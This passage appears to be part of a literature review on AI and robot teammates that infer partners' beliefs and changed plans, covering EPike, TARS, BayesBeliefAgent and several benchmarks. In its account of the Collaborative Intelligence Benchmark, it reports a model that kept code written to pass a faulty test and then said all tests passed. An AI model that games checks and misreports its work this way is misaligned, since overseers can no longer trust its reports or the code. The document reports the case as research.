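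Zhang and Williams (2023), in *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs*, drop this assumption in a program called Epistemic Pike, or EPike. In their example, a robot fetches a container and a person fetches a drink. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person thinks either container works for either drink. A robot running Pike would wrongly assume the person knows the rule, so it might take the mug and expect the person to fetch coffee. The person might then fetch juice.

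EPike represents these beliefs with epistemic logic, a formal account of who believes what. Possible worlds are ranked by how plausible each agent finds them, and an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it finds most plausible. EPike's worlds differ in the rules for completing the task, whereas worlds in epistemic logic usually differ in facts such as where the mug is.

Here, world 1 includes the rule about containers and world 2 does not. The robot believes it is in world 1, and it believes that the person finds world 2 more plausible. Zhang and Williams write this as

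B_R ¬sat(mug ∧ juice) and B_R B_H sat(mug ∧ juice),

where B_R means "the robot believes", B_H means "the human believes", and sat means "is possible under the rules". In words, the robot believes that juice in the mug won't work, and also believes that the person thinks it will.

The robot can act, wait, explain, announce an intention or ask a question. If it explains the rule and the person accepts the explanation, only world 1 remains. If it announces that they are making coffee, the person still does not know the rule, but coffee is now fixed in both worlds, so the person will fetch coffee. A question removes the worlds that do not fit the answer.

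EPike also infers people's beliefs from their actions, assuming that people do only what they think can work. Suppose the robot took the mug, thinking the person probably knew the rule, and then saw the person pick up the juice. It would infer that the person did not know the rule, but by then the container and drink would no longer match. To avoid such failures, EPike has to account for what its partner might do next.

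### Choosing whether to wait, tell or ask

EPike uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the most promising. It predicts the partner's next action from the partner's beliefs, then evaluates the result using its own beliefs. A continuation scores 0 if the task fails, and 1 if the task succeeds or if three more physical actions pass without failure. EPike penalizes talking by multiplying the score by 0.9 for an explanation or question and by 0.85 for an announcement. If a move could lead to several situations, EPike uses the score of the worst.

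For the person who does not know the rule about containers, the scores work out as follows.

| Robot's next move | Score if either can go first | Score if the container must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 |
| Explain the rule | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Announce coffee | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Take the mug and say nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If either the drink or the container can come first, the robot should wait for the person to choose a drink and then fetch the matching container. The person does not need to know the rule. If the container must come first, waiting achieves nothing because the person is waiting too. The robot should explain the rule instead. Silently taking the mug scores 0.5 because the person is equally likely to choose coffee or juice.

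Asking is the best move when the person knows the rule and has already decided on a drink, but the robot doesn't know which drink and the container must come first. Explaining the rule would not help, because the person already knows it. The robot cannot safely take either container, since each is wrong for one of the drinks. If it asks whether the person wants coffee, it can fetch the right container whatever the answer, so the question scores 0.9. If the person could have gone first, the robot could have watched instead of asking.

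The hospital robot would face the same choice if the two wings needed different equipment. It would have to load up in the lobby before it could see where the rescuers were, so it should ask.

EPike also checks after every action whether the task has succeeded or failed, and tells its partner if the partner may not know. For example, if the person picks up the juice and the robot cannot reach the glass, the robot says that the task has failed and explains why. The theory of joint intentions requires team members to do much the same.

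### How EPike performed

All the teammates in these experiments were software. Zhang and Williams paired either two copies of EPike or two copies of a simplified Pike that assumed its partner shared its beliefs. The tasks included versions of the drinks example, word puzzles, search and rescue, and randomly generated sequences of actions. In the random tasks, the partners disagreed about up to three rules.

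EPike succeeded more often than Pike on the random tasks when given enough computing time, and it failed less often at every time limit. When EPike did not succeed, it usually had not found a good move in time, whereas Pike tended to make a wrong one. Sometimes both copies of EPike waited forever, for instance because each expected the other to act. Zhang and Williams suggest that a robot could take its next-best action after waiting a long time.

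EPike was nearly as fast as Pike when the partners agreed, but it slowed considerably as they disagreed about more rules. Larger tasks also took longer.

A copy of EPike should be unusually predictable to another copy, because both make decisions by the same method. Like the software drone pilot, EPike might do worse with people. It also assumes that everyone sees every action and hears every message, and that the true situation is among the worlds it starts with, which would be hard to guarantee in a human team. If the rescuers crossed to the west wing out of the robot's sight, EPike would have no action from which to infer what had changed.

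### Intervening when the risk is high enough

On a 2018 research cruise around Hawaii, Zhang saw crew members who were mapping the seafloor sometimes disagree about which jobs they had to complete. *Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans* (Zhang, 2024) describes her later program, TARS, which coordinates a team from outside and is designed for teams whose members may not see all of one another's actions. TARS estimates the probability of different combinations of beliefs among the members and uses these estimates to calculate the risk that the team will fail. It intervenes only if that risk exceeds a set limit.

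For example, suppose TARS estimates a 30 per cent chance that the person does not know the rule about containers, and that a person who does not know it will pick the wrong drink half the time. The risk of failure is then 15 per cent. TARS would speak if its limit were 10 per cent and stay silent if it were 20 per cent.

TARS would not interrupt two players who are certain to finish but will waste ten steps, whereas Socratic, the coach from Seo and colleagues, might do so to save those steps. TARS's limit on risk is more suitable when failure matters much more than delay, as in surgery.

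MIT AeroAstro's *AI assistant monitors teamwork to promote effective collaboration* describes a test in a simulated home, where a robot running EPike had to match a container to a person's drink. The robot sometimes misjudged what the person wanted. TARS consistently intervened and told the robot the person's true intention, so that it fetched the right container. Correcting a program's belief about its partner in this way is easier than advising people, as Socratic did.

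TARS consistently intervened, but this does not show how often it would interrupt a team that was doing well. Judging whether its risk limit was useful would require that information. Like EPike, TARS chooses from a list of possible beliefs that its designers supply. The researchers hope to use machine learning to generate new possibilities while the team is working.

### Predicting a plan from what a teammate knows

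A robot may have to predict a teammate's plan before it has seen the teammate do anything. *Coordination in Human-Robot Teams Using Mental Modeling and Plan Recognition* (Talamadupula, Briggs and colleagues) studies this in a search-and-rescue scenario. A commander in room 3 is about to treat casualties in room 5. Medical kits are in room 4, which is nearby, and in room 2, at the other end of a long hallway. Somebody asks the robot to bring a kit to room 1. The robot should take the kit the commander does not want, or one of them will waste a trip.

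To predict the commander's plan, the robot gives the goal it has heard about and everything it thinks the commander believes to an automated planner. The planner finds that the commander should collect the kit in room 4 on the way to room 5, so the robot goes to room 2.

In another version, someone has just put the kit in room 4 and told only the robot. The planner must now predict what the commander will do from the commander's outdated view of the building, which does not include the new kit. It predicts that the commander will make the long walk to room 2, so the robot should take the kit in room 4.

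The researchers demonstrated the method on a physical robot and ran simulations in which they varied the locations of the kits, the commander's goals and what the commander knew. No person played the commander. Instead, the researchers compared the robot's predictions with what a rational person would do. Some cases had several equally good plans, so they made the comparison twice, assuming first that the commander preferred to pick up a kit early and then that the commander preferred to do so late. The robot predicted the right kit in all 90 cases under the first assumption and in 80 under the second.

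They then measured how often the robot avoided going for the commander's kit in 120 cases.

| Robot | No conflict, commander picks up kit early | No conflict, commander picks up kit late |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in room 2, no model of the commander | 55.8% | 47.5% |
| Starts in room 3, no model of the commander | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Starts in room 3, with a model of the commander | 100.0% | 91.7% |

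Without a model, a robot that starts in room 3 often chooses the same kit as the commander, who also starts there. With a model, it almost always avoids the conflict. But the researchers assumed that the robot was right about what the commander knew, so the figures do not show what happens when that information is out of date.

### When the robot's information is out of date

Suppose somebody tells the commander about the new kit over a radio channel the robot cannot hear. The robot still expects the commander to go to room 2, so it goes to room 4, where the commander is also going. It would be just as bad if the robot assumed the commander had heard about the new kit when nobody had passed on the news.

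| What the commander knows about | What the robot thinks the commander knows about | Commander goes to | Robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kits | Both kits | Room 4 | Room 2 |
| Only the old kit | Only the old kit | Room 2 | Room 4 |
| Both kits | Only the old kit | Room 4 | Room 4 |
| Only the old kit | Both kits | Room 2 | Room 2 |

In this scenario, a robot with an outdated model conflicts with the commander every time, because it picks the kit it predicts the commander will not use. A robot that picked at random would conflict half the time.

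Reports of the commander's movements could reveal the error. Talamadupula and colleagues propose using such reports when the robot knows only some of the commander's goals. For each possible goal, the robot calculates

P(observations | goal) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the cost of reaching the goal without the observed actions minus the cost of reaching it with them. The parameter β controls how strongly the robot expects people to choose cheaper plans. With β = 1, a goal scores 0.88 if the observed actions make it two minutes quicker to reach and 0.12 if they make it two minutes slower. The robot can repeat the calculation when it receives new reports, which could also help it notice a changed goal.

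But this method considers different goals while keeping fixed what the robot thinks the commander believes. If the commander enters room 4, and the robot thinks the commander does not know about the kit there, it will look for another reason for the visit. The robot will detect that its prediction was wrong, but it may conclude that the commander has a new goal when the commander has the same goal and has learned about a closer kit.

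Telling the commander would be simpler. If the robot says, "I'm taking the kit in room 2, and there's another in room 4," it avoids the conflict in all four cases, provided the commander hears the message. This tells the commander what the robot intends to do and that there is a second kit, which the commander may not know about. The robot does not need to know which case it is in.

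## Kitchen partners who switch tasks midway

In the breakfast example, Pike reported failure if Alice put the mug back and took a glass, because it could not undo a choice it had recorded. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues at Yale University designed a cooking robot for partners who change their minds in this way (*I've Changed My Mind*, 2025). They assume that a person may abandon one recipe partway through and start another without telling the robot. When that happens, the robot has the wrong model of the person and can correct it only from the person's next actions.

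Their opening example is a robot helping a mason on a building site. After it has brought water, sand and cement, rain stops the outdoor work and the crew goes inside to put up drywall. The machinery is too loud for the mason to tell the robot, but the robot can see the mason reach for drywall screws instead of bricks. It then has to work out which of its deliveries are still useful. The crew can use the water to rinse tools, but it doesn't need more mortar.

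### Detecting a new recipe

The robot starts with a list of recipes and a large sample of the ways a person could carry out each one. The person and the robot take turns, and neither can repeat an action or skip a turn. After each of the person's actions, the robot checks whether everything the person has done fits a single recipe. It assumes the plan has not changed until no recipe fits, then concludes that the person has switched.

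Suppose the person starts a berry smoothie and then switches to a fruit parfait. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the smoothie needs water, yogurt, sugar, strawberries and blueberries. The parfait needs the same ingredients, but with oats instead of water.

| Person's action | In the smoothie? | In the parfait? | Recipe that fits everything so far |
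|---|---|---|---|
| Collects water | Yes | No | Smoothie |
| Gets strawberries | Yes | Yes | Smoothie |
| (changes to the parfait) | | | |
| Gets yogurt | Yes | Yes | Smoothie |
| Gets blueberries | Yes | Yes | Smoothie |
| Gets oats | No | Yes | Neither |

The person changes recipes after the second action, but the robot does not detect the change until the fifth. In the meantime, the person fetches two things that both recipes need, and the robot takes two turns while still following the smoothie recipe. It does no harm if it fetches the sugar and a glass, but it wastes a turn if it switches on the blender. A more sophisticated rule could hardly do better, because fetching yogurt is no evidence for either recipe unless people making a parfait tend to fetch it at a different point.

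Whether the robot reports a change also depends on who collected the water, because the robot detects contradictions and a change of mind does not always produce one. If the robot had collected it, everything the person did would fit the parfait, and the robot would never report a change. This would do little harm, since the robot could still infer the right recipe as the evidence built up.

### Which past actions still count

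Once the oats appear, some of the person's earlier actions are left over from the old recipe. No recipe would fit the whole history, but if the robot discarded all of it, it would lose the strawberries and blueberries, which are still good evidence.

The robot therefore looks for the largest part of the history that, together with the new action, fits a single recipe. It first tries removing actions that few recipes use, because a widely used step is more likely to be part of the new plan too. With all 30 of the group's recipes included, removing one earlier action at a time gives these results.

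| Action removed | What remains | Recipe that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | Water, yogurt, blueberries, oats | None |
| Blueberries | Water, strawberries, yogurt, oats | None |
| Yogurt | Water, strawberries, blueberries, oats | Oatmeal with fruit |
| Water | Strawberries, yogurt, blueberries, oats | Parfait with fruit |

The robot cannot tell whether the water or the yogurt is the leftover, so it keeps a list of actions for each explanation. It tracks up to three lists at once and adds each new action to all of them. It reports another change only when no list fits a recipe any longer.

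This makes the robot sensitive to mistakes. For example, a person making a parfait might fetch yogurt, oats and strawberries, then pick up an onion by accident. No recipe contains all four, so the robot reports a change and starts a new list with only the onion on it. When the person goes back to the parfait and fetches sugar, the robot reports a second change because no recipe contains both onion and sugar. It then searches the whole history again and recovers the parfait. Both reports are false alarms, but the robot spends only one turn helping with the wrong dish.

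### Making the next move informative

The robot also chooses its own actions so that the person's next one will reveal more. For each possible action a, it calculates

attraction(a) = number of recipes still possible that a would help.

The robot looks three actions ahead and prefers the sequence with the highest total attraction score, counting only its own turns. Suppose two kinds of oatmeal and four kinds of parfait are still possible. A spoon is useful for all six, so it scores 6, while sugar scores 4, salt scores 2 and an onion scores 0. The robot fetches the spoon. Nobody can fetch it again, so the person has one fewer action that doesn't reveal which recipe they are making, and will sooner have to choose between salt for the oatmeal and sugar for the parfait.

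If the robot also counted the person's turns, it would favour futures in which the person did something that suited every recipe, which would not help it work out which recipe the person was following. Steps that the recipes share are also a safe choice for a robot that may be wrong about the recipe.

Ghose and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related method with simulated people who never changed their minds. A meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody did anything unnecessary. Their robot added 0.7 steps, compared with 7.0 for a robot that put more weight on gaining information and 11.0 for one that acted on its current estimate of the recipe. Versions that looked only for shared steps, or only for informative ones, did worse than the one that looked for both.

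But the method relies heavily on the rules of the experiment. A real cook could wait to see what the robot did next, or fetch the salt and the sugar together.

### Tests of the Yale robot

Ghose and colleagues used simulated people for their main test of changing goals. Thirty recipes give 870 ways to start one and finish another, and they ran each pair three times. Some simulated people kept to one recipe, some switched once at a random point, and some switched once and also had a 10 per cent chance of a mistake at every step.

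The researchers mainly compared the Yale robot with one using an older method, Recursive Bayesian, which also allows for changing goals but relies on a short history of recent actions and isn't designed to influence the person. When the simulated people kept to one recipe, both robots stopped making wrong guesses about halfway through. When the people switched, the Yale robot identified the new recipe sooner, made its last wrong guess earlier and wasted fewer steps. It also did better when the people made mistakes. The researchers present these results mostly as graphs, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state.

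None of their four measures counts false alarms. Without mistakes, a session took an average of 28.7 steps, about 14 of them by the person. A person with a 10 per cent error rate would therefore make about 1.4 mistakes for every real change of recipe. The robot evidently recovered from many of these mistakes, but the results do not show how often it reported a change that had not happened.

The physical test was a single demonstration in which one of the researchers played the cook. The cook began a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait, and the robot detected the switch when the cook put yogurt in the glass instead of the blender. It then fetched oatmeal and helped add the fruit. Given the same actions, Recursive Bayesian did not detect the switch until the final step. The cook described each action aloud, so the robot did not have to recognise them by sight.

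The robot also needs every dish to be on its list. If a person invents one, the robot will probably report a string of changes between recipes that the person is not making. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) removes the fixed list by having a language model propose dishes that fit the person's actions and stated preferences. The best version asked about two clarifying questions per meal on average and made 3.1 mistakes, compared with 11 or more for the alternatives. But it assumes the person's goal stays the same, and the researchers left changing goals to future work.

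### Correct predictions without a matching response

The Yale robot makes a new plan every turn, so it acts on its new estimate at its next turn, which many language-model agents fail to do. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what somebody will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to it. People usually have both.

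They tested both with rock, paper, scissors. The opponent was a program that played one move, such as rock, 100 times in a row, so the language model should soon have played only paper. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against such an opponent, random play scores an average of 1 point less per round than the best reply.

LLAMA-2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8 per cent of the time. If it had played the best reply to its predictions, it would have given up only 0.05 points per round, but it gave up 0.97, hardly better than random play. Mixtral, another open model, predicted almost as well and gave up 0.54.

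### The contradiction test

Goel and colleagues built BayesBeliefAgent to narrow the belief-action gap between recognising a partner's new task and responding to it. The agent plays a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two players make steak and mushroom burritos. A language model picks a skill, such as boiling rice, and an ordinary program carries it out for up to 30 steps. The language model normally makes no further decision until the skill ends.

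The agent keeps an estimate of which skill the partner is currently using and updates it by Bayes' rule. It cannot see the partner's program, so it judges how likely an action is by how it would act itself if it were using that skill. A partner with different habits could therefore look as if it had changed tasks.

To decide whether to interrupt its own skill, the agent takes the partner skill it considered most likely before the latest action and calculates

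ℓ = product of P(action | that skill) over the partner's recent actions.

If ℓ is below 0.04, the partner's behaviour contradicts the estimate. The agent must check this before it updates its belief. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the partner has been chopping and now walks to the sink. For simplicity, the test covers only that action.

| | Chopping | Washing plates |
|---|---|---|
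| Belief before the action | 90% | 10% |
| Probability of walking to the sink | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Belief after the action | 23% | 77% |

Before the update, the agent's best estimate is that its partner is chopping. Walking to the sink has a probability of only 0.02 under that estimate, so the agent detects a contradiction. After the update, its best estimate is that the partner is washing plates, which explains the action well. If the agent tested for a contradiction only after the update, it would find none and would continue with a skill it had chosen to suit a partner who was chopping.

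The partner may only be stepping out of the way, so the agent interrupts itself only if four further conditions hold. Its best estimate must have stayed the same for three updates and have a probability of at least 65 per cent, so that there is a firm expectation to contradict. The agent must also be partway through a skill, and at least six steps must have passed since its last interruption. The language model then receives the updated estimate and chooses a skill again.

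These conditions filter out many odd actions but not all. None requires a second piece of evidence, so one sufficiently unlikely step can still interrupt an agent that was confident about its partner. The language model may then choose the same skill again, in which case the false alarm adds one extra decision.

The product shrinks even when nothing has changed, as with the hospital robot's thirty ordinary trips. It covers up to ten actions, and if each expected move has a probability of 0.7, the product falls below 0.04 on the tenth. This cannot have caused many interruptions in practice, since in most settings the agent interrupted itself fewer than four times in a game of 2,400 steps. An average probability per action would still be a safer measure.

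### What the interruptions changed

The partners were 12 programs that Goel and colleagues had trained to prefer different jobs. One group favoured or avoided plating and washing, another chopping and cooking rice, and a third fetching mushrooms and rice. The partners switched jobs as the cooking required, but each followed one fixed policy throughout. The agent's model of its partner could therefore be wrong about the current task, but no partner adopted a new strategy. Goel and colleagues left tests with people to future work.

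The tests used three kitchen layouts, called Open, Ring and Forced Coordination. The table compares BayesBeliefAgent with a language-model agent that did not interrupt itself when its partner changed tasks. Each cell lists BayesBeliefAgent's result first.

| Measure | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's skill estimated correctly | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
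| Belief-action gap | 0.20 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.38 | 0.42 / 0.47 |
| Suitable skill within three steps of a contradiction | 0.66 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.26 |
| Both players doing the same job | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.23 / 0.30 | 0.37 / 0.41 |

In the Open kitchen, the two agents' estimates of their partners were equally accurate, but BayesBeliefAgent failed to act on a correct estimate about half as often as the other agent. The difference must therefore come from how the agents used their estimates.

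The paper is inconsistent about what the other agent was. In the main comparison, it is ProAgent, an existing language-model planner. In the caption of a more detailed breakdown, it is BayesBeliefAgent with interruption switched off, and the differences in that breakdown exactly match those in a separate comparison with that version. If the caption is right, the evidence is stronger, because the two agents differed only in whether they could interrupt themselves.

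The gap also depends on what counts as a suitable response. The researchers used a fixed table of which jobs go together, regardless of what was happening in the kitchen. If the partner is boiling rice, the agent may prepare meat, handle the plates or assemble a burrito. The table doesn't include delivering a finished burrito, so an agent that correctly recognised its partner's job and went to serve a waiting customer would add to the gap. The researchers applied the same table to both agents, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between them, but the absolute figures are less reliable than the comparison.

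### Replanning less often

An agent could also avoid outdated plans by replanning constantly. Goel and colleagues tried three simpler triggers. One made the agent replan every ten steps, another whenever the partner finished a skill or was holding something relevant, and the third whenever a separate language model judged that it should. Each table cell gives the average score, then the number of replans per game.

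| Kitchen and partners | BayesBeliefAgent | Regular intervals | Partner events | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 / 2.0 | 1,490 / 43.0 | 1,510 / 169.0 | 1,480 / 119.0 |
| Open, chopping and rice | 337 / 1.8 | 515 / 15.0 | 304 / 50.4 | 403 / 34.0 |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,420 / 3.0 | 1,395 / 51.0 | 1,370 / 115.0 | 1,400 / 98.0 |
| Ring, plating and washing | 663 / 1.6 | 695 / 66.9 | 629 / 107.1 | 721 / 97.1 |
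| Ring, chopping and rice | 231 / 7.5 | 218 / 76.3 | 202 / 87.5 | 201 / 110.6 |
| Ring, fetching ingredients | 506 / 9.3 | 416 / 52.8 | 455 / 110.9 | 558 / 103.3 |

No trigger consistently produced the highest score. The contradiction test achieved similar scores with far fewer replans, which matters because each replan takes time and a call to a language model. In the first row, the agent that reacted to partner events replanned about 85 times as often and scored slightly lower. An agent that could replan instantly and without calling a language model would have much less reason to use the test.

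Another comparison separated two uses of the partner estimate, informing the language model and interrupting a skill. In the Open kitchen with partners from the plating and washing group, the agent scored 1,080 with neither use, 1,190 when the language model received the estimate but nothing could interrupt a skill, 1,405 when the estimate could trigger an interruption but the language model never received it, and 1,533 with both. Scores varied by more than 400 points between runs, so the ranking is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that timely interruptions helped more than giving the language model the estimate.

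The benefit was much smaller elsewhere. The full agent scored reliably higher than the version that could not interrupt itself in only two of seven comparisons, both in the Open kitchen. With the chopping and rice partners in the Ring kitchen, the full agent scored 33 points lower, but that difference and the small fall in the belief-action gap could both be due to chance. The changes in score and belief-action gap in Forced Coordination could also be due to chance. Scores there rarely rose above 20, and an agent that noticed its partner's new task often still failed to choose a useful one of its own.

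Goel and colleagues attribute the problem to the language model that does the planning. They used GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, and neither was consistently better. In the Open and Ring kitchens, the belief-action gap differed by at most 0.03 between the two models, so using the newer one was not enough to close it. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which might plan better.

### Agents trained for the same kitchen

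BayesBeliefAgent beat the other language-model agents in most settings but usually lost to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by playing the game many times. In seven of nine settings, the better of its two versions still scored below the stronger of two such agents, GAMMA and TALENTS. Some of these losses were trivial, such as 395 against 398, but others were large. With partners that favoured or avoided fetching ingredients in the Ring kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent scored 506 and TALENTS scored 1,237.

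TALENTS also tracks partners who change what they are doing. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes how TALENTS learns a set of partner strategies from recorded games and practises a response to each. During a game, it gives more weight to the strategies that predict the partner's actions well. An algorithm called fixed share moves a little weight back to the other strategies after every step so that none is ruled out.

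Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gives strategy A a weight of 99.9 per cent when the partner switches to B, and that each new action is four times as likely under B. With ordinary Bayesian updating, the agent must see five actions before B has more weight than A. If it moves 5 per cent of each strategy's weight to the other before the first action and again after every action, it needs only two. However, a few odd actions can then mislead it more easily when the partner hasn't switched.

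The researchers tested TALENTS with other programs and with people in an online study, and report that it did better than existing agents with both. However, somebody has to train it for each new game, whereas BayesBeliefAgent can use a language model without training it further.

The two approaches may work well together. BayesBeliefAgent and TALENTS scored 1,917 as a pair in the Open kitchen and 1,792 in the Ring kitchen, while two copies of TALENTS scored 1,391 and 1,108.

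### Recognising other problems and still failing

A much larger study found that language models fail in a similar way at other kinds of teamwork. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) introduced the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, 240 tasks that test how a model behaves when something goes wrong in its team. For example, a teammate may press for an unsafe shortcut or leave out an important fact without realising that it matters. The teammates were other language models and a character with fixed lines, and no people took part.

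The researchers counted a failure only if the model could solve the same task alone with all the facts. The 19 models had 5,415 failed runs, and in 46 per cent of them the model had already recognised the problem. For the strongest models, it was 62 per cent. These percentages are probably too low, because they are based on what models wrote to their teammates, and a model may recognise a problem without mentioning it.

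In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 took over a coding job from a weaker model, which had added a line that returned a wrong answer so that the code would pass a faulty test. Opus called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all the tests passed. In another task, a supplier announced that prices would rise on Monday. Opus read the notice four times and protected its own orders, but never opened the team's queue, where an absent colleague had an £18,640 order planned for that day.

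Only the coding case resembles a belief-action gap. In the purchasing case, Opus never found out that its colleague needed help. Failures like this were typical of tasks that called for initiative, information from a teammate or attention to somebody's feelings. The models had recognised the problem in 12 to 20 per cent of failures on those tasks, compared with 63 to 88 per cent in the other five areas.

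The benchmark supports Goel and colleagues' result only by analogy, because it did not test whether a model noticed that its team had changed plans. The two percentages also measure different things, since 46 per cent is a share of failures and the belief-action gap is a share of decisions. In 1,031 of the benchmark's runs, a model gave in to a pushy teammate in a negotiation, and in 86 per cent of these it had pushed back first. That is roughly a third of the failures that followed recognition, and it is debatable whether they were all bad teamwork. Under this pressure, the strongest models' deals were still worth 95 per cent of the best possible total on average.

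The remedy may differ too. In the kitchen, the language model had often made no decision since its partner changed tasks, so an interruption gave it the chance to respond. Wu and colleagues' models were already discussing the problem. Interrupting a model again after it has objected to a shortcut and then approved it might change nothing, because it has already had a chance to reconsider.

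## Language models reading a team's conversations and documents

The kitchen agents had to infer a partner's new task from movements, but people often reveal a change of plan in what they say or write. A language model can search a team's conversations and files for signs that its members no longer share a plan. In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) did this with transcripts of pairs of people working together. Their program was outside the team, and the two people were the ones who could have the wrong model of the task or of each other.

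### Four kinds of mismatch in a team's talk

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz track each person's beliefs, goals and commitments, and sort the mismatches into four types.

| Type | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief contradiction | Two members believe opposite things | The leader expects the east wing to collapse in 30 minutes, but the safety officer thinks it will stand for two hours |
| Omission | One member lacks something a teammate knows | A hazardous-materials specialist knows that a spill calls for special gear, but the leader does not |
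| False belief | A member's belief conflicts with the known facts | A navigator places missing hikers three miles north when they are three miles south |
| Unsupported belief | Nothing confirms or contradicts a member's belief | A searcher reports tapping from the northwest that nobody else heard and no beacon recorded |

A missed change of plan usually starts as an omission. When the rescuers in the hospital cross to the west wing, they have a new goal that the robot lacks. If the robot then announces a delivery to the east wing, the transcript contains a contradiction, which is easier to find than an omission. A program also needs a reliable record of the facts to identify false beliefs, and an agent working with a team seldom has one.

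In the experiment, 20 pairs played four eight-minute levels of a video game, looking for objects to photograph. Both players stood on the same tower. The Spotter had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far, while the Photographer had powerful binoculars but no descriptions, so they had to talk. Fog or white noise disrupted each level a little over five minutes in.

A language model found 1,447 discrepancies in the transcripts, ranging from 44 to 176 per pair. They averaged 18 per level, or one every 27 seconds. Most were omissions. False and unsupported beliefs were rare, and levels that had any usually had no more than two.

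The game probably caused many of the omissions, because it gave the descriptions to one player and the view to the other. The method may also overcount omissions, because it infers them by comparing what a person's role implies they should know with what they have expressed. A Photographer who hears "white vehicle" and silently starts looking for one may look the same in a transcript as one who missed the message.

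Kowalyshyn and Scheutz then predicted the number of discrepancies in each pair's fourth level by averaging the first three:

predicted count = (level 1 + level 2 + level 3) ÷ 3.

A pair with 24, 18 and 12 discrepancies would have a predicted count of 18. Across the 20 pairs, the correlation between predicted and observed counts was 0.56 (p = 0.01), so the predictions accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in observed counts.

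They warn that stable differences between teams could explain this result. If one pair has about 30 discrepancies in every level and another has about 10, each pair's average over the first three levels will predict its fourth well, even if nothing in those levels affected the fourth. A stronger test would be to check whether a pair that had more discrepancies than its own usual number in one level also had more than usual in the next.

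An average is also a poor way to detect a sudden change. One pair had many discrepancies in the first two levels, far fewer in the third, and many again in the fourth. The prediction for the fourth level was reasonable only because the pair went back to its old habits.

The four types may still be useful for choosing a repair. Many pairs had fewer contradictions by the last level, which suggests that they were settling disagreements as they talked. Omissions stayed at a steadier rate. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz propose regular, structured reports for teams with many omissions, and a guided discussion for teams whose contradictions persist.

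### How far to trust the detector

To validate the detector, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz scored two of the pairs on how much of three targets they had visually confirmed. Team 8 earned 8 of 19 points and Team 16 earned 5, and neither found the hardest target. The detector had reported significantly more discrepancies for Team 16. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz describe this as a strong correlation, but ranking two teams at random would give the right order half the time. The scores also do not show whether any particular discrepancy was real.

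An earlier study, *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025), used the same four types and had better evidence of what people believed. It used six recorded conversations between a searcher inside a building and a director elsewhere with an incomplete map. Three language models and a pair of people each read the transcripts and wrote down, after every utterance, what the searcher and director believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Two people with access to video from the searcher's head camera wrote the reference version. A language model then listed the discrepancies between each account and the reference.

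| Who wrote the account | Discrepancies reported | Unsupported beliefs among them | Share of reports that were correct, in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | About 1,250 | 645 | 87.6% |
| Gemma | About 1,270 | 446 | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | About 3,400 | 1,510 | 72.5% |
| People | About 1,580 | 233 | 52.4% |

The models attributed many more unsupported beliefs to the searcher and director than the people did. Their errors were concentrated in references to places and garbled speech, so a remark such as "the next room on the left" could easily lead to a mistake. The last column comes from checking the judge's reports by hand. Almost half of the discrepancies the judge reported in the human account were false alarms, and the check did not count discrepancies the judge missed.

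The 2026 paper does not name its detector, so these error rates may not apply to that detector. The paper describes it as performing as well as human annotators, but people working from transcripts also made many mistakes in the earlier study. The three models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Researchers can also ask the people in the conversation what they were thinking. For *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 25 pairs completed a map task in which a guide with a marked route helped a follower draw it. Afterwards the participants reviewed their own actions, 2,987 in total, and recorded their reasoning, what they thought their partner intended, and how clear they had been about the team's goal. The researchers then had language models predict these answers.

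GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet correctly predicted followers' answers about the team's goal 68 to 75 per cent of the time, but guides' answers 35 to 48 per cent of the time. Always guessing "clear on what to do" might have worked better for the guides, since that made up 57 per cent of all the answers in an average test session. The models also had each person's earlier answers, which an agent in a real team would not have.

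Chen and colleagues suggest that guides are harder to read because much of their planning never appears in the conversation. The same is largely true of a team leader deciding whether to abandon the east wing, so the agent may have little evidence of a change of plan until the leader speaks. Even a correct prediction that the leader is "clear on what to do" would not identify which wing the leader has chosen.

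### Noticing and fixing misunderstandings in conversation

An agent that takes part in the conversation can ask questions and accept corrections, which is how people normally maintain their common ground. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tests how well this works between a person and a language model, using a puzzle for two players who communicate by text. The Helper sees a target pattern of four tiles. The Worker has 24 tiles, many of them similar, and has to recreate the pattern without seeing it.

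Forty people each played with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, half as Helpers and half as Workers. In half the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's board each time the Worker reported a move. After a practice puzzle, each pair solved four more that used the same tiles in new arrangements, so they could develop short names for the tiles and learn from their mistakes.

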